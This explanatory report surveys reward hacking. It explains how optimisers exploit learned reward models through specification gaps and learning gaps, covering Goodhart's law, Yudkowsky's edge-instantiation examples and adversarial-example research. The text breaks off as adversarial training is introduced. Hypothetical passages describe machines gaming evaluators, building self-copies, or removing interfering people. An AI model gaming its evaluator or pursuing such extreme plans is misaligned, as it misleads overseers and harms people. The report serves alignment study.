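# Edge instantiation or adversarial non-robustness: why optimised outputs exploit their evaluators

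## What an evaluator exploit is and the two gaps that can produce one

Developers often improve AI systems by search, in which an optimiser looks for outputs or plans that an evaluator scores highly. The evaluator may be a neural network trained on human judgements, a language model prompted to act as a judge, a suite of software tests or a person with a rating form. The score stands in for the output's actual quality, which is harder to measure. An evaluator exploit is an output that scores very high but has little of the value the designers wanted the score to track.

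In a well-known example, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*) trained a network to score summaries of Reddit posts, then trained a language model to write summaries that the network scored highly. People liked the summaries better after light optimisation, but heavy optimisation turned them into pleading near-gibberish. One post complained about a replacement at work who watched Netflix all day, and its summary began "employee stubbornly postponees replacement citing personal reasons despite tried reasonable compromise offer???". Summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a wish to learn gymnastics used many of the same phrases. Under the heaviest optimisation, human labellers tended to prefer the summaries that the network scored lower.

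Researchers usually call exploiting an evaluator "reward hacking". *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating language models, defines it as improving a measured objective by exploiting "omissions or artifacts" instead of improving the intended outcome. An omission is something the evaluation standard leaves out, and an artifact is a quirk of the evaluator that applies the standard. Researchers disagree largely about which of the two causes evaluator exploits.

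### How a reward model learns its scores

The usual learned evaluator for language models is the reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. It is trained on comparisons because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out, annotators find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. In the book's running example, the prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source, and the annotator picks this second answer. Stiennon and colleagues released about 65,000 comparisons of this kind between summaries.

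Engineers take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and add one that produces a single score r. The Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, connects the scores to the choices:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change the probabilities. By convention, Stiennon and colleagues set the average score of the human-written reference summaries to 0.

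Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes other kinds of reward model, including some that predict whether an answer will be correct and some that score each step of a chain of reasoning. He regards the reward signal as at best a proxy for the real objective. On ordinary text it can still be a decent proxy. In the summarisation work, the larger of the two main reward models agreed with human labellers on 66.5% of comparisons between summaries of news articles, although it had not been trained on that kind of text. The labellers agreed with one another on 66.9%.

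### How an optimiser uses the scores

The simplest optimiser is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged. The model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the system keeps the top one. Reinforcement learning alters the language model's weights over many rounds so that high-scoring responses become more likely. To keep the model from moving too far from its starting version, practitioners usually subtract a penalty from the reward. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that their penalty keeps the model from collapsing onto a single kind of output and keeps its outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on.

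Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far optimisation has moved a language model from its original state. The model, which researchers call a policy in this setting, assigns a probability to every possible response. KL is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one, averaged over many responses drawn from the optimised policy. It is zero when optimisation has not changed the policy.

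For best-of-n there is a short formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula for KL follows from ranking the responses. Each response the model could write has a rank u between 0 and 1, from lowest-scoring to highest, and a single draw is equally likely to land anywhere in that range. The best of n draws falls below u with probability u^n, so its density is n·u^(n−1). KL is the average logarithm of that density, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, so KL is log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 1,000, this is 6.91 − 0.999, or about 5.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used n = 60,000 in one test, which raises KL only to about 10.

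Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n increases, the formula grows without limit, but the true KL never exceeds log 2, about 0.69. The formula is close to the true KL when the n samples are unlikely to contain repeats, as one would expect with long free text.

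KL is also a limited measure of how hard a system has optimised. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n to reach a similar result, so 6 nats reflects different amounts of optimisation in the two methods. Within one method, KL is a fair guide to how far the outputs have drifted.

Drift matters because a reward model learns from a limited sample. An input is off-distribution when it is unlike the model's training data. Suppose that the longer answer is always the better one in the training data. A reward model may then learn that longer is better, and keep giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where length helps. Gao and colleagues give this example and add that they had seen optimised policies write very long answers where people wanted short ones. Overoptimisation means optimising a proxy score past the point where the intended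 value begins to fall.

### The learning gap and the specification gap

In the length example, the source of the error is unclear. The annotators may have disliked the overlong answers, in which case the network learned their preferences inaccurately. Or someone may have told them to favour detail, in which case the network accurately learned the judgements they gave.

Three letters help to keep these cases apart. Let E be the score that the trained evaluator gives. Let C be the criterion, meaning the standard the designers set for the evaluator, applied without error to every input. Let V be the intended value, what the designers want from an output. Then, for any output,

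E − V = (E − C) + (C − V)

E − C is the learning gap, where the network fails to compute its criterion. C − V is the specification gap, where the criterion omits or misstates something wanted. This split was devised for this report to compare the positions.

Suppose a company trains a model to score summaries from 0 to 10. It asks annotators to reward summaries that mention every main point and read smoothly, but doesn't think to tell them that summaries must not contain made-up claims.

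| Summary | E | C | V | Learning gap (E − C) | Specification gap (C − V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and accurate | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Smooth and complete, with an invented happy ending | 9 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| A string of stock phrases that happens to excite the network | 9 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Padded, with one invented detail | 9 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

An optimiser uses only the E column, so the last three summaries tie for first place, but they need different repairs. Labelling a few thousand strings of stock phrases as bad would train the network to reject the gibberish but leave the happy ending's score at 9. Adding a line about accuracy to the instructions and collecting new labels would fix the happy ending but might do nothing about the gibberish.

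The gaps can also offset each other. Suppose the network learned from its general training to score invented endings lower, and gives that summary 5 where the criterion would give 9. The learning gap is −4 and the specification gap is still +6, so the total error is 2. Training the network to match the stated criterion exactly would raise the error to 6.

Gao and colleagues draw a similar distinction between two mismatches: one between a reward model and its training labels, and one between those labels and what people actually intend. Their experiments isolate the first by replacing the human labellers with a large "gold" reward model and training smaller reward models on its choices. This gave the criterion a definite value on every output, however odd. They name the absence of the second mismatch as the main limitation of their work.

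By contrast, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a single "proxy gap", the true objective minus the proxy reward, and treats wordiness, flattery and tampering with the evaluator as different ways of exploiting it. This is enough to catalogue failures, but not to choose between explanations that both predict a large proxy gap.

### Where the split is hard to draw

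Exploits of software tests are easy to classify. If the criterion is "these tests pass", a test suite computes it exactly, so any exploit belongs to the specification gap. *EvalSafetyGap* cites reports by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, in which frontier models exploited visible tests, cached answers or an evaluation's timer.

The two gaps are much harder to tell apart when the criterion is human judgement. Reward-model builders commonly take the criterion, C, to be "what human raters would say", which has a clear meaning only where raters know what to say. Gao and colleagues recall a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. The same behaviour can be a fault of specification or of learning, depending on which verdict C refers to. If C is the verdict the rater gave on the spot, the hand met the criterion and the fault is in the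 specification. If C is the verdict the same rater would give after seeing the hand from the other side, the labels were wrong and the fault is in learning.

Confusion causes similar trouble without any deception. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers carefully and kept checking their work, yet researchers on the project agreed with each other only 73% of the time. Optimisation may make matters worse. Labellers agreed with one another on 70.8% of comparisons between summaries from the larger supervised model, but on 60.4% of comparisons between summaries from the larger model trained against the reward model. The second figure has a margin of about 6 points either way, and the optimised summaries may simply have been closer in quality. Still, an optimiser could well end up on the inputs where "what raters would say" has the least definite answer. Anyone who claims that an exploit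 belongs to one gap therefore has to state which C they assume.

### Goodhart's law and the two readings

Much of the literature discusses exploits under the heading of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms behind it:

- Regressional: selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for the error in the proxy, an effect that decision analysts know as the optimiser's curse.
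- Extremal: very high values of the proxy occur in unusual conditions, where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds.
- Causal: an intervention on the proxy breaks or bypasses the link between proxy and goal, as when a teacher raises grades by altering them.
- Adversarial: another agent with different goals exploits the choice of metric for its own ends.

These mechanisms explain how selection makes a score diverge from a goal, but not whether the network or its criterion is at fault. Extremal Goodhart in particular can involve either. Gao and colleagues class the off-distribution failures of reward models as extremal, and their set-up ensures that those failures are learning gaps. A written rule that rewards detail without limit would fail at the same extreme even without a network.

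The edge-instantiation reading is named after a term from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who holds that most objectives, whether stated or taught, reach their maximum at an extreme that looks wrong to us. On this reading, even an evaluator that measured C perfectly would give its top score to something strange, because C is incomplete and the search finds the output whose score gains most from what C leaves out.

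On the non-robustness reading, exploits come from errors in the network. It scores ordinary outputs accurately but misjudges unfamiliar ones, much as an image classifier errs on adversarial examples, which are inputs chosen to make it err. An evaluator that computed C correctly everywhere would give the exploiting outputs low scores.

Others reject the choice between the two gaps, either because they think selection for error occurs in both or because they blame the decision to maximise an evaluation at all.

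If exploits come mostly from the learning gap, developers should improve training with more comparisons, larger reward models, and adversarial training, in which they search for the network's errors and train on what they find. If exploits come mostly from the specification gap, these changes only make the reward model more accurate at scoring the wrong thing, and developers need a better objective or weaker optimisation instead. Weakening optimisation is a poor way to tell which gap is responsible. A heavier KL penalty keeps outputs both away from the extremes of the criterion and close to the reward model's training data, so we would expect exploits to fall in either case.

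## The case for edge instantiation: the highest-scoring option lies at an extreme

The argument for edge instantiation starts with a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, and a machine that searches for the outcome with the highest number. The designers choose a rule that gives a high score to the ordinary good outcome they have in mind. In *Edge instantiation*, a LessWrong wiki article he last edited in 2016, Yudkowsky hypothesises that most utility functions people might try to "formalize or teach" score some weird extreme even higher, and that a strong enough search will find it.

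His best-known example comes from his reply to a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. Hibbard suggested that machines learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then take human happiness as their goal. Yudkowsky argued that a very powerful machine of this kind would fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. If the score counts smiles and ignores their size, the machine scores highest by making each smile as small as possible, because smaller smiles use less matter and leave more for others.

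In another example, borrowed from the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, someone tells a machine to fill a cauldron, expecting it to fetch about four buckets of water and stop. But the machine's score increases with the amount of water touching the inside of the cauldron, so 4,000 buckets score higher than four, and the machine floods the workplace.

In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) stated the general principle that a system optimising a function of n variables, when the objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad. The size of a smile is an unconstrained variable. Yudkowsky gives the further example of a machine that maximises human safety and drives human freedom to zero.

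Russell's principle shows how edge instantiation differs from mere vagueness. Many things count as smiles, so a machine that picked one at random would sometimes pick an odd one, but a machine that maximises would do so systematically because the ordinary ones score lower.

### The argument without a neural network

This can happen even when the evaluator isn't learned. Suppose a writer has up to ten hours to divide between checking facts and polishing prose, and the evaluator gives 1 point for each hour of checking and 1.1 for each hour of polishing. On a graph with one activity on each axis, the possible plans form a triangle. Working longer always raises the score, so the best plan lies on the sloping side, where all ten hours are used. Along that side, each hour moved from checking to polishing adds 0.1 points, so the best plan is the corner with ten hours of polishing and no checking.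 With any number of variables, a linear objective over a bounded region with flat sides always reaches its maximum at a corner.

The evaluator in this example didn't leave out fact-checking. It undervalued it slightly, and the writer stopped doing it.

A corner isn't necessarily bad, though. If the intended value is also linear, its best point is a corner too, and may be the same one. A curved objective can peak in the middle of the region, when each extra hour brings less than the one before. But even a curved score can lead to an extreme if it omits something, such as checking. Time spent checking then adds nothing to the score, so the optimiser will move hours from checking to polishing as long as another hour of polishing adds anything at all.

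*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) applies the corner argument to systems that act over many steps. It describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Total reward is a linear function of these frequencies, and the frequencies that policies can achieve form a many-sided solid. The policies at its corners always take the same action in a given state.

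This picture also explains why optimising a proxy can help at first. Training starts from a policy inside the solid and moves in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the direction of the true reward, the true reward rises too. When the path reaches a face of the solid, it has to turn and follow the face, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

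To see how often this happens, Karwowski and colleagues generated small artificial worlds, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and random environments with up to 512 states. They blended pairs of random rewards into proxies at various distances from the true reward, then optimised each proxy increasingly strongly. True reward rose and later fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This is far short of Yudkowsky's "most utility functions", but the two claims don't match exactly. The percentage depends on how many proxies lay close to the true reward, and true reward can finish well below its maximum without ever falling. Even so, the geometry of corners alone doesn't support "most", and the stronger argument depends on what the objective leaves out.

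### What happens to an omitted attribute

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person whose utility rises with each of several attributes of the world, and a machine whose objective rises with some of those attributes and doesn't depend on the rest. All the attributes draw on a shared resource, so past a certain point the machine can increase one only by reducing another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

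They prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it a little and spend the freed resource on an attribute that its objective includes. This would raise the score, so the machine would not yet have reached its best state.

Their illustration is a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers optimise only revenue and engagement quality. In the simulation, utility rose, levelled off and then fell below its starting level, whichever two attributes the objective included.

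The size of the loss depends on how low the omitted attributes can go. If none of the four can fall below zero, the best attainable total is 20, with 5 of each. Optimising the designers' objective would give about 7.07 each to revenue and engagement and nothing to the other two, for a total of 14.1. That is a loss of about 30%, which is serious but far less extreme than a world filled with molecular smiley faces.

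The loss can be much larger when people badly need at least a little of everything. Suppose a budget of 10 is split between two goods, a and b, and each must receive at least 0.1. The intended value is V = ln a + ln b. The natural logarithm rises steeply near zero and then flattens, so the first units of each good matter most. The designers forget b, so the criterion is C = ln a.

| a | b | Criterion C | Intended value V |
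|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.69 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 2.29 | −0.01 |

From 2/8 to 5/5, both columns improve, so the criterion tracks the intended value well. After that V declines, slowly at first. The last step, from 9/1 to 9.9/0.1, adds less than 0.1 to the criterion and lowers the intended value by 2.2. An optimiser that stopped slightly short of the maximum would have avoided most of the damage. A better-trained evaluator would not help, because one that computed ln a perfectly would still score 9.9/0.1 highest.

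If b could fall to 0.001, V at the criterion's optimum would be −4.6. As the minimum for b approaches zero, V falls without limit, while C never exceeds 2.31. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version. Indefinitely optimising any objective that leaves out an attribute can cause an arbitrarily large loss of value if some omitted attribute can fall far enough, and if pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable.

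Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a milder conclusion because they assume an agent that partly shares its designers' aims. The agent weighs each quality by a mixture of what the evaluator rewards and what the designers value, so a quality the evaluator omits gets weight only from the designers' values. They prove that this agent puts less effort into the omitted qualities than the designers would want, and they call this a structural equilibrium that no bug fix can remove.

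The size of the shortfall depends on the mixture. Suppose an agent dividing the budget of 10 gives half its weight to the evaluator and half to the designers' values. It chooses 6.7/3.3, and V is 3.10, close to the best possible 3.22. If it gives the evaluator nine-tenths of the weight, it chooses 9.1/0.9 and V is 2.11. Neither split looks like a weird extreme. An answer whose facts the model checked a little too hastily can fit Wang and Huang's theorem without being an evaluator exploit. *EvalSafetyGap* lists under-investment in unmeasured qualities separately from exploitation of a learned reward, and warns against combining the two in one rate.

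### Why patches are expected to fail

An obvious response to the budget example is to require more b. A rule that b must be at least 3 gives 7 of a and 3 of b, with a V of 3.04, nearly as good as the best split. This patch works because the designers know what they forgot. Suppose there is also a third good, c, which they have not noticed, and V is ln a + ln b + ln c. With the same patch, the optimiser moves the shortage to c, choosing 6.9 of a, 3 of b and 0.1 of c. V is then 0.73, compared with 3.61 for an even split.

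Yudkowsky expects this to be the usual outcome. In the cauldron story, the designers respond to the flood by forbidding the machine to move more than 50 kilograms of material. It moves less than 50 kilograms to build other machines, and they flood the workplace instead. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, has a similar story about a machine with the goal of human happiness. At first it tells jokes and takes out people's rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers add a large penalty for that, and it switches to cocaine. They penalise every known drug, and it sets out to invent a new one. Later it plans to pay humans to administer heroin, and then to run an advertising campaign so that people take it voluntarily.

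Each new plan is the smallest change that escapes the latest penalty. Heroin scored highly mainly because it makes people feel happy, so anything similar also scores highly unless a penalty specifically covers it.

The pattern depends on three conditions. The system must choose plans by their consequences, so that plans close to the forbidden one share its advantage. The setting must be too rich for anyone to list all the neighbouring plans. And the system must lack an exact definition of success. Noughts and crosses is too simple to meet the second condition, because a designer can check every square. Chess is rich enough, but its rules define winning exactly, so chess programmers never have to prohibit one undesirable kind of checkmate after another.

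Patches may work better if a system can learn from them. In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its owners forbid it to break white vases, and it then breaks a blue one. The owners could keep adding colours, or the robot could infer from the first few prohibitions that it shouldn't break vases. Armstrong asks, but doesn't answer, whether a system that has learned not to vacuum the cat or use bleach on paintings could work out that it must not imprison small children. Yudkowsky's position implies that it could not do so reliably, because a few labelled examples cannot pin down everything people would consider bad. Modern language models generalise from examples far better than the systems he was discussing, so this part of his case is weaker than it was in 2016.

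Yudkowsky also doubts that asking the machine for less would help. Suppose the cauldron machine gets 1 point if there are at least four buckets of water in the cauldron and 0 otherwise. Extra water earns nothing, but the machine cannot be sure that the cauldron will stay full. A plan with a 99.99% chance of success has a higher expected score than one with a 99.9% chance, so the machine has a reason to build copies that keep refilling the cauldron in case something goes wrong. Flooding the workplace would still be acceptable if the designers told the machine to accept any plan with at least a 99.9% chance of success. If any stage of the search ranks the acceptable plans by something else, such as how little disk space they take to compute, the flood might rank first.

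Armstrong gives a mathematical version in *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*. He finds Russell's claim plausible for objectives that push some quantity very high or very low, but not obviously true for ordinary targets. A factory machine that has to produce exactly 15 widgets seems to have no use for extreme measures. Let v be the number it produces, and let its utility be −(v − 15)². The expected utility of a plan is then

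−(variance of v) − (average of v − 15)²

Any plan that averages 15 makes the second term zero, but the first term still rewards the machine for making its output more predictable. A typical plan with a standard deviation of 2 scores −4, and a plan that cuts the standard deviation to 0.1 scores −0.01. The highest-scoring plans therefore have an ordinary average but an extremely low variance, which the machine might achieve by building spare capacity, taking control of its suppliers or removing people who could interfere.

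These arguments about probability and variance apply to machines that can act on their surroundings. A best-of-n sampler that picks one summary out of a thousand cannot control suppliers or build a copy of itself. The claim about omitted qualities is the part of the case that applies to evaluators that score text.

Repeated correction can succeed in theory. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person can gain utility at every step by continually updating the objective to cover the attributes that matter most at that moment. The machine must not waste resources, and it must change the world slowly compared with the rate of correction. In their model, a machine that leaves every attribute omitted from the objective unchanged is also safe to optimise. Without any such restriction, only switching the machine off immediately guarantees against a loss.

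Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, accepted most of the argument in a comment on the Arbital page. He agreed that maximising some goal while ruling out bad solutions one by one "looks totally doomed", so he expected sensible developers to avoid designs that maximise an explicitly defined goal. Yudkowsky answered that advanced systems would probably maximise something over a rich space of options at some point, whatever their designers called it.

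### What the argument assumes

The case rests on three main premises. The first is that human values are complex. If a short formula captured everything people care about, designers could write it down, and the highest-scoring outcome would be the one they wanted. The second is that the objective leaves out some of what matters or gives it the wrong weight. The third is that the search is strong enough to reach options the designers didn't consider.

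Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* illustrates the premise about search with a 2009 talk by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. He proposed that an AI should maximise its gain in compression, meaning how much more compactly it learns to describe what it observes. He expected this to motivate science and art, which both reveal patterns. Yudkowsky pointed out that the machine could do better by building a device that encrypts long runs of ones and zeros and then reveals the key. The encrypted data look random until the key arrives, and then almost all of it compresses at once. People tend to think of options they would like themselves, and Schmidhuber had compared only the options that occurred to him, while the machine would choose from a larger set.

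If an evaluator covered everything that matters, with the right weights, the premise of omission would be false and the criterion C would equal the intended value V. Even with complex values and a strong search, searching harder would only find better outputs. In the budget example, 5/5 would be the highest-scoring split if the evaluator scored ln a + ln b. Yudkowsky accepts this and lists full coverage as one way to avoid the problem, alongside machines that optimise less hard and machines that avoid large effects on the world.

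Wang and Huang make the same exception, since their theorem requires the evaluation to cover fewer qualities than the task has. They consider complete coverage unrealistic outside formal verification. They argue that the quality of an AI agent that uses tools depends on how each pair of tools works together as well as on each tool separately. If every pair matters, 10 tools give 55 qualities to check, and 100 tools give 5,050. They expect spending on evaluation to grow much more slowly than the number of qualities.

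They also argue that one overall score could not cover all these qualities, because a single number gives the agent only one dimension of feedback. This argument fails because, in their own model, the designers' objective is also a single number, and an agent that maximised it would do exactly what the designers want. Whether a single score is good enough depends on which qualities affect it. A language-model judge may respond to many qualities that nobody thought to list, because its training text describes them. Finding out whether such a judge covers enough of them requires testing, because the answer does not follow from the theorem.

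### Broad and narrow readings

Yudkowsky's phrase "formalize or teach" covers objectives that a machine learns from examples. According to Arbital, we shouldn't relax about where a utility function's maximum lies just because the function is large, complicated and learned. On this broad reading, edge instantiation includes the learning gap as well as the specification gap.

The dispute over smiling faces involved both. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) objected that even a simple neural network can learn to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. He said Yudkowsky was imagining a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to make that distinction. Yudkowsky responded in *Magical Categories* (2008) that if the training pictures show smiles, frowns, cats, boats and cars, a concept of "smile" that includes molecular smiley faces and one that excludes them both fit the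 pictures perfectly, so the pictures don't determine which one the machine will learn.

He then supposed that Hibbard succeeded and the machine learned exactly which human expressions count as smiles. He thought the result would still be disastrous, because the machine would fix people's faces into permanent smiles and manufacture more of them. If the criterion is "human smiles", the molecular faces fall in the learning gap, because they violate the criterion and an accurate recogniser would reject them, as Hibbard said. The permanently fixed faces satisfy the criterion, so they fall in the specification gap and a better recogniser would not help. The molecular faces, the most famous example of edge instantiation, are therefore a poor one for arguing that even a perfect evaluator would go wrong.

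The broad reading is also hard to test against non-robustness, because almost any worthless output that scores high can count as a strange extreme of whatever function the network learned. The near-gibberish summaries that Stiennon and colleagues obtained can count as one. A narrow reading, which places the fault in the criterion itself, makes predictions that could be wrong.

On the narrow reading, exploits should truly meet the criterion, so a careful person who applied only the written standard would also give them high marks. That person would give high marks to the summary with the invented happy ending, but not to the string of stock phrases.

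Retraining on new labels collected under the same standard should also bring back the same kind of exploit. If the developers add the missing requirement, that exploit should disappear, and a new one should take advantage of something else they left out.

Finally, on the narrow reading, an output that exploits one evaluator should also exploit others trained separately on the same criterion. Networks that start from different random weights and learn from different samples of labels will make somewhat different mistakes, but an output that satisfies the criterion should score well with all of them. Agreement is only moderate evidence for the narrow reading, since networks that share a pretrained base model or a batch of flawed labels could make the same mistake. Disagreement is stronger evidence against it, because omissions in the common criterion cannot explain why one network gives an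 output an enormous score and the others give it a very low one.

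## The case for non-robustness: the network mislearned what it was taught

In 2013 researchers reported that changes to a photograph too small for people to notice could make an accurate neural network image classifier mislabel it. Reward models are also neural networks, trained with similar methods. If they have the same weakness, an optimiser can find worthless outputs that a reward model scores highly, even when the criterion it was taught leaves nothing out.

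### How gradient ascent finds an adversarial example

Training a network uses the gradient, which lists how much the network's error would change if each of its weights rose slightly. The training program shifts every weight in the direction that lowers the error, then calculates the gradient again. An attacker can apply the same method to the input. The attacker keeps the weights fixed, uses the gradient to find how the error would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, and shifts every pixel in the direction that raises the error. Repeating this step is called gradient ascent on the input.

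Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a version with a single step:

new image = old image + ε × sign(gradient)

The sign function keeps only the direction, up or down, so every pixel moves by the same small amount, ε. A change no larger than the smallest step an 8-bit image can record was enough to change the answer of GoogLeNet, then a leading classifier. A larger ε, a quarter of the range from white to black, left handwritten digits easy to read, but a good network misread 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

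The same attack on a reward model would raise the score r instead of the error. Words can't change by small fractions as pixels can, so best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning work with whole outputs, but they can also find a network's errors. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) lists simple guess-and-check among the attacks that fool image classifiers, and best-of-n sampling is much the same procedure.

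### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues blamed non-robustness on linearity. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of an image's 784 pixels by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1 and adds up the results. An attacker who moves every pixel by 0.25 in the direction of its weight raises the score by 0.025 per pixel, or 19.6 in total. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.7. The attacker's advantage over random noise grows with the number of pixels.

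Real networks aren't linear overall, but engineers build them from nearly linear parts because this makes the networks easier to train. As a check, Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a linear classifier trained to tell 3s from 7s. The attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

Later evidence went against part of this explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured how often a network's response bends along a line through the space of images, and found more bends in the adversarial direction than in a random one. Networks are therefore not especially linear where the attack succeeds, although many small changes can also add up in a curved function.

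### Patterns that predict well but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues trace adversarial vulnerability to the data in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. In a task with two classes, let y be 1 for one class and −1 for the other. A feature f is useful if the average of y·f(x) over images x is positive, so that its sign tends to match the class. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker changes each image in the most damaging way allowed.

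Suppose a faint texture averages 0.3 on birds and −0.3 on bicycles, and an attacker can shift it by 0.5 without visibly altering the picture. The texture is useful for telling the two classes apart, but an attack can lower its average on birds to −0.2, which indicates the wrong class.

Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They picked a class at random for each training image, altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. An image labelled "cat" might therefore still look like a dog to people. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for ordinary training.

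In a harder version, all the images in a given class, such as dogs, got the same wrong label. Visible shapes now consistently pointed to the wrong answer, yet the new network still got 43.7% right. The invisible alterations must have contained patterns that help to classify real photographs.

On this account the network did its job well, because nothing in the labels favoured shapes over faint textures. Yudkowsky had similarly argued against Hibbard that the training pictures don't determine which concept a machine will learn. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner 2020) goes further and treats the fragile features as useful for prediction, though people can't recognise them, perhaps because our eyesight isn't sharp enough. That defence is weaker for a reward model, which is usually meant to match human judgement and so makes an error whenever such a pattern leads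 it away from what people would say.

Gao and colleagues described a preference for long answers, which fits this account. Length predicts quality in the training comparisons but stops predicting it once an optimiser pads the text.

Some adversarial examples don't fit this account. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that exploit no useful feature, so a network trained on them doesn't learn to classify real images well. They claim only that fragile features are enough to keep networks vulnerable.

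### Rare errors in high dimensions

Errors can be extremely rare and still lie close to almost every input. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Spheres*, showed this on an artificial task with two classes of points in 500 dimensions. One class lies on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre, so a classifier only has to measure the distance from the centre. They trained a network on 50 million points, tested it on 20 million new ones and found no errors.

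Gradient ascent along the surface of the spheres did find errors. The error nearest to a random point on the inner sphere was on average 0.18 away, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

They proved that any classifier with a small error rate on this task must have errors close to typical inputs. In n dimensions, the average distance from an input to the nearest error is at most about z/√n, where z grows very slowly as errors become rarer. In 500 dimensions, this limit is about 0.10 for an error rate of one in a hundred (z = 2.3) and 0.23 for one in ten million (z = 5.2). Making errors 100,000 times rarer therefore only slightly more than doubles the limit.

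A simpler network shows how this can happen. It squares each of a point's 500 coordinates (after a rotation), multiplies each square by a learned coefficient and adds up the results. If the total is below 1, it assigns the point to the inner sphere. It classifies every point correctly only if all 500 coefficients lie between 0.59 and 1. They all fell in this range when the network was trained on unlimited data. When it was trained on a million examples, 325 fell outside the range, yet the network again made no errors on 20 million random points.

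A random point is spread fairly evenly over all 500 axes, so the errors from coefficients that are too high and too low cancel out. A search can pick a point that lies mainly along the axes whose coefficients are too high, so the errors don't cancel. In the same way, a reward model's agreement with labellers on ordinary outputs is weak evidence that it will agree with them on the outputs an optimiser selects.

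Ordinary training doesn't correct this, because it minimises average error. When Gilmer and colleagues started the simpler network with every coefficient in the right range, further training lowered the average loss but made the worst case much worse. Adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps.

How far this carries over to real data is less certain. On handwritten digits, an ordinary network's nearest error was on average 1.3 away from an image, but an error set of about the same total size could lie as far as 6.6 away. Such networks could therefore become more robust without becoming more accurate.

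*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) gives a more pessimistic theorem. In high dimensions, almost every point in a class is close to the class boundary, whatever the boundary's shape, provided the class takes up enough of the space. The two spheres take up almost none of their space, so the theorem's condition does not hold for them, and *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a nearly perfect classifier for them that withstands attack. At least for this task, a robust solution exists that standard training fails to find.

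Researchers haven't settled on one explanation. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes another, in which a network's features interfere with each other because it stores more features than it has neurons. Under all these accounts, a network can do very well on ordinary inputs and very badly on inputs selected by a search.

### Adversarial training

If search can find a network's errors, developers can train on what it finds. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave this idea its standard form:

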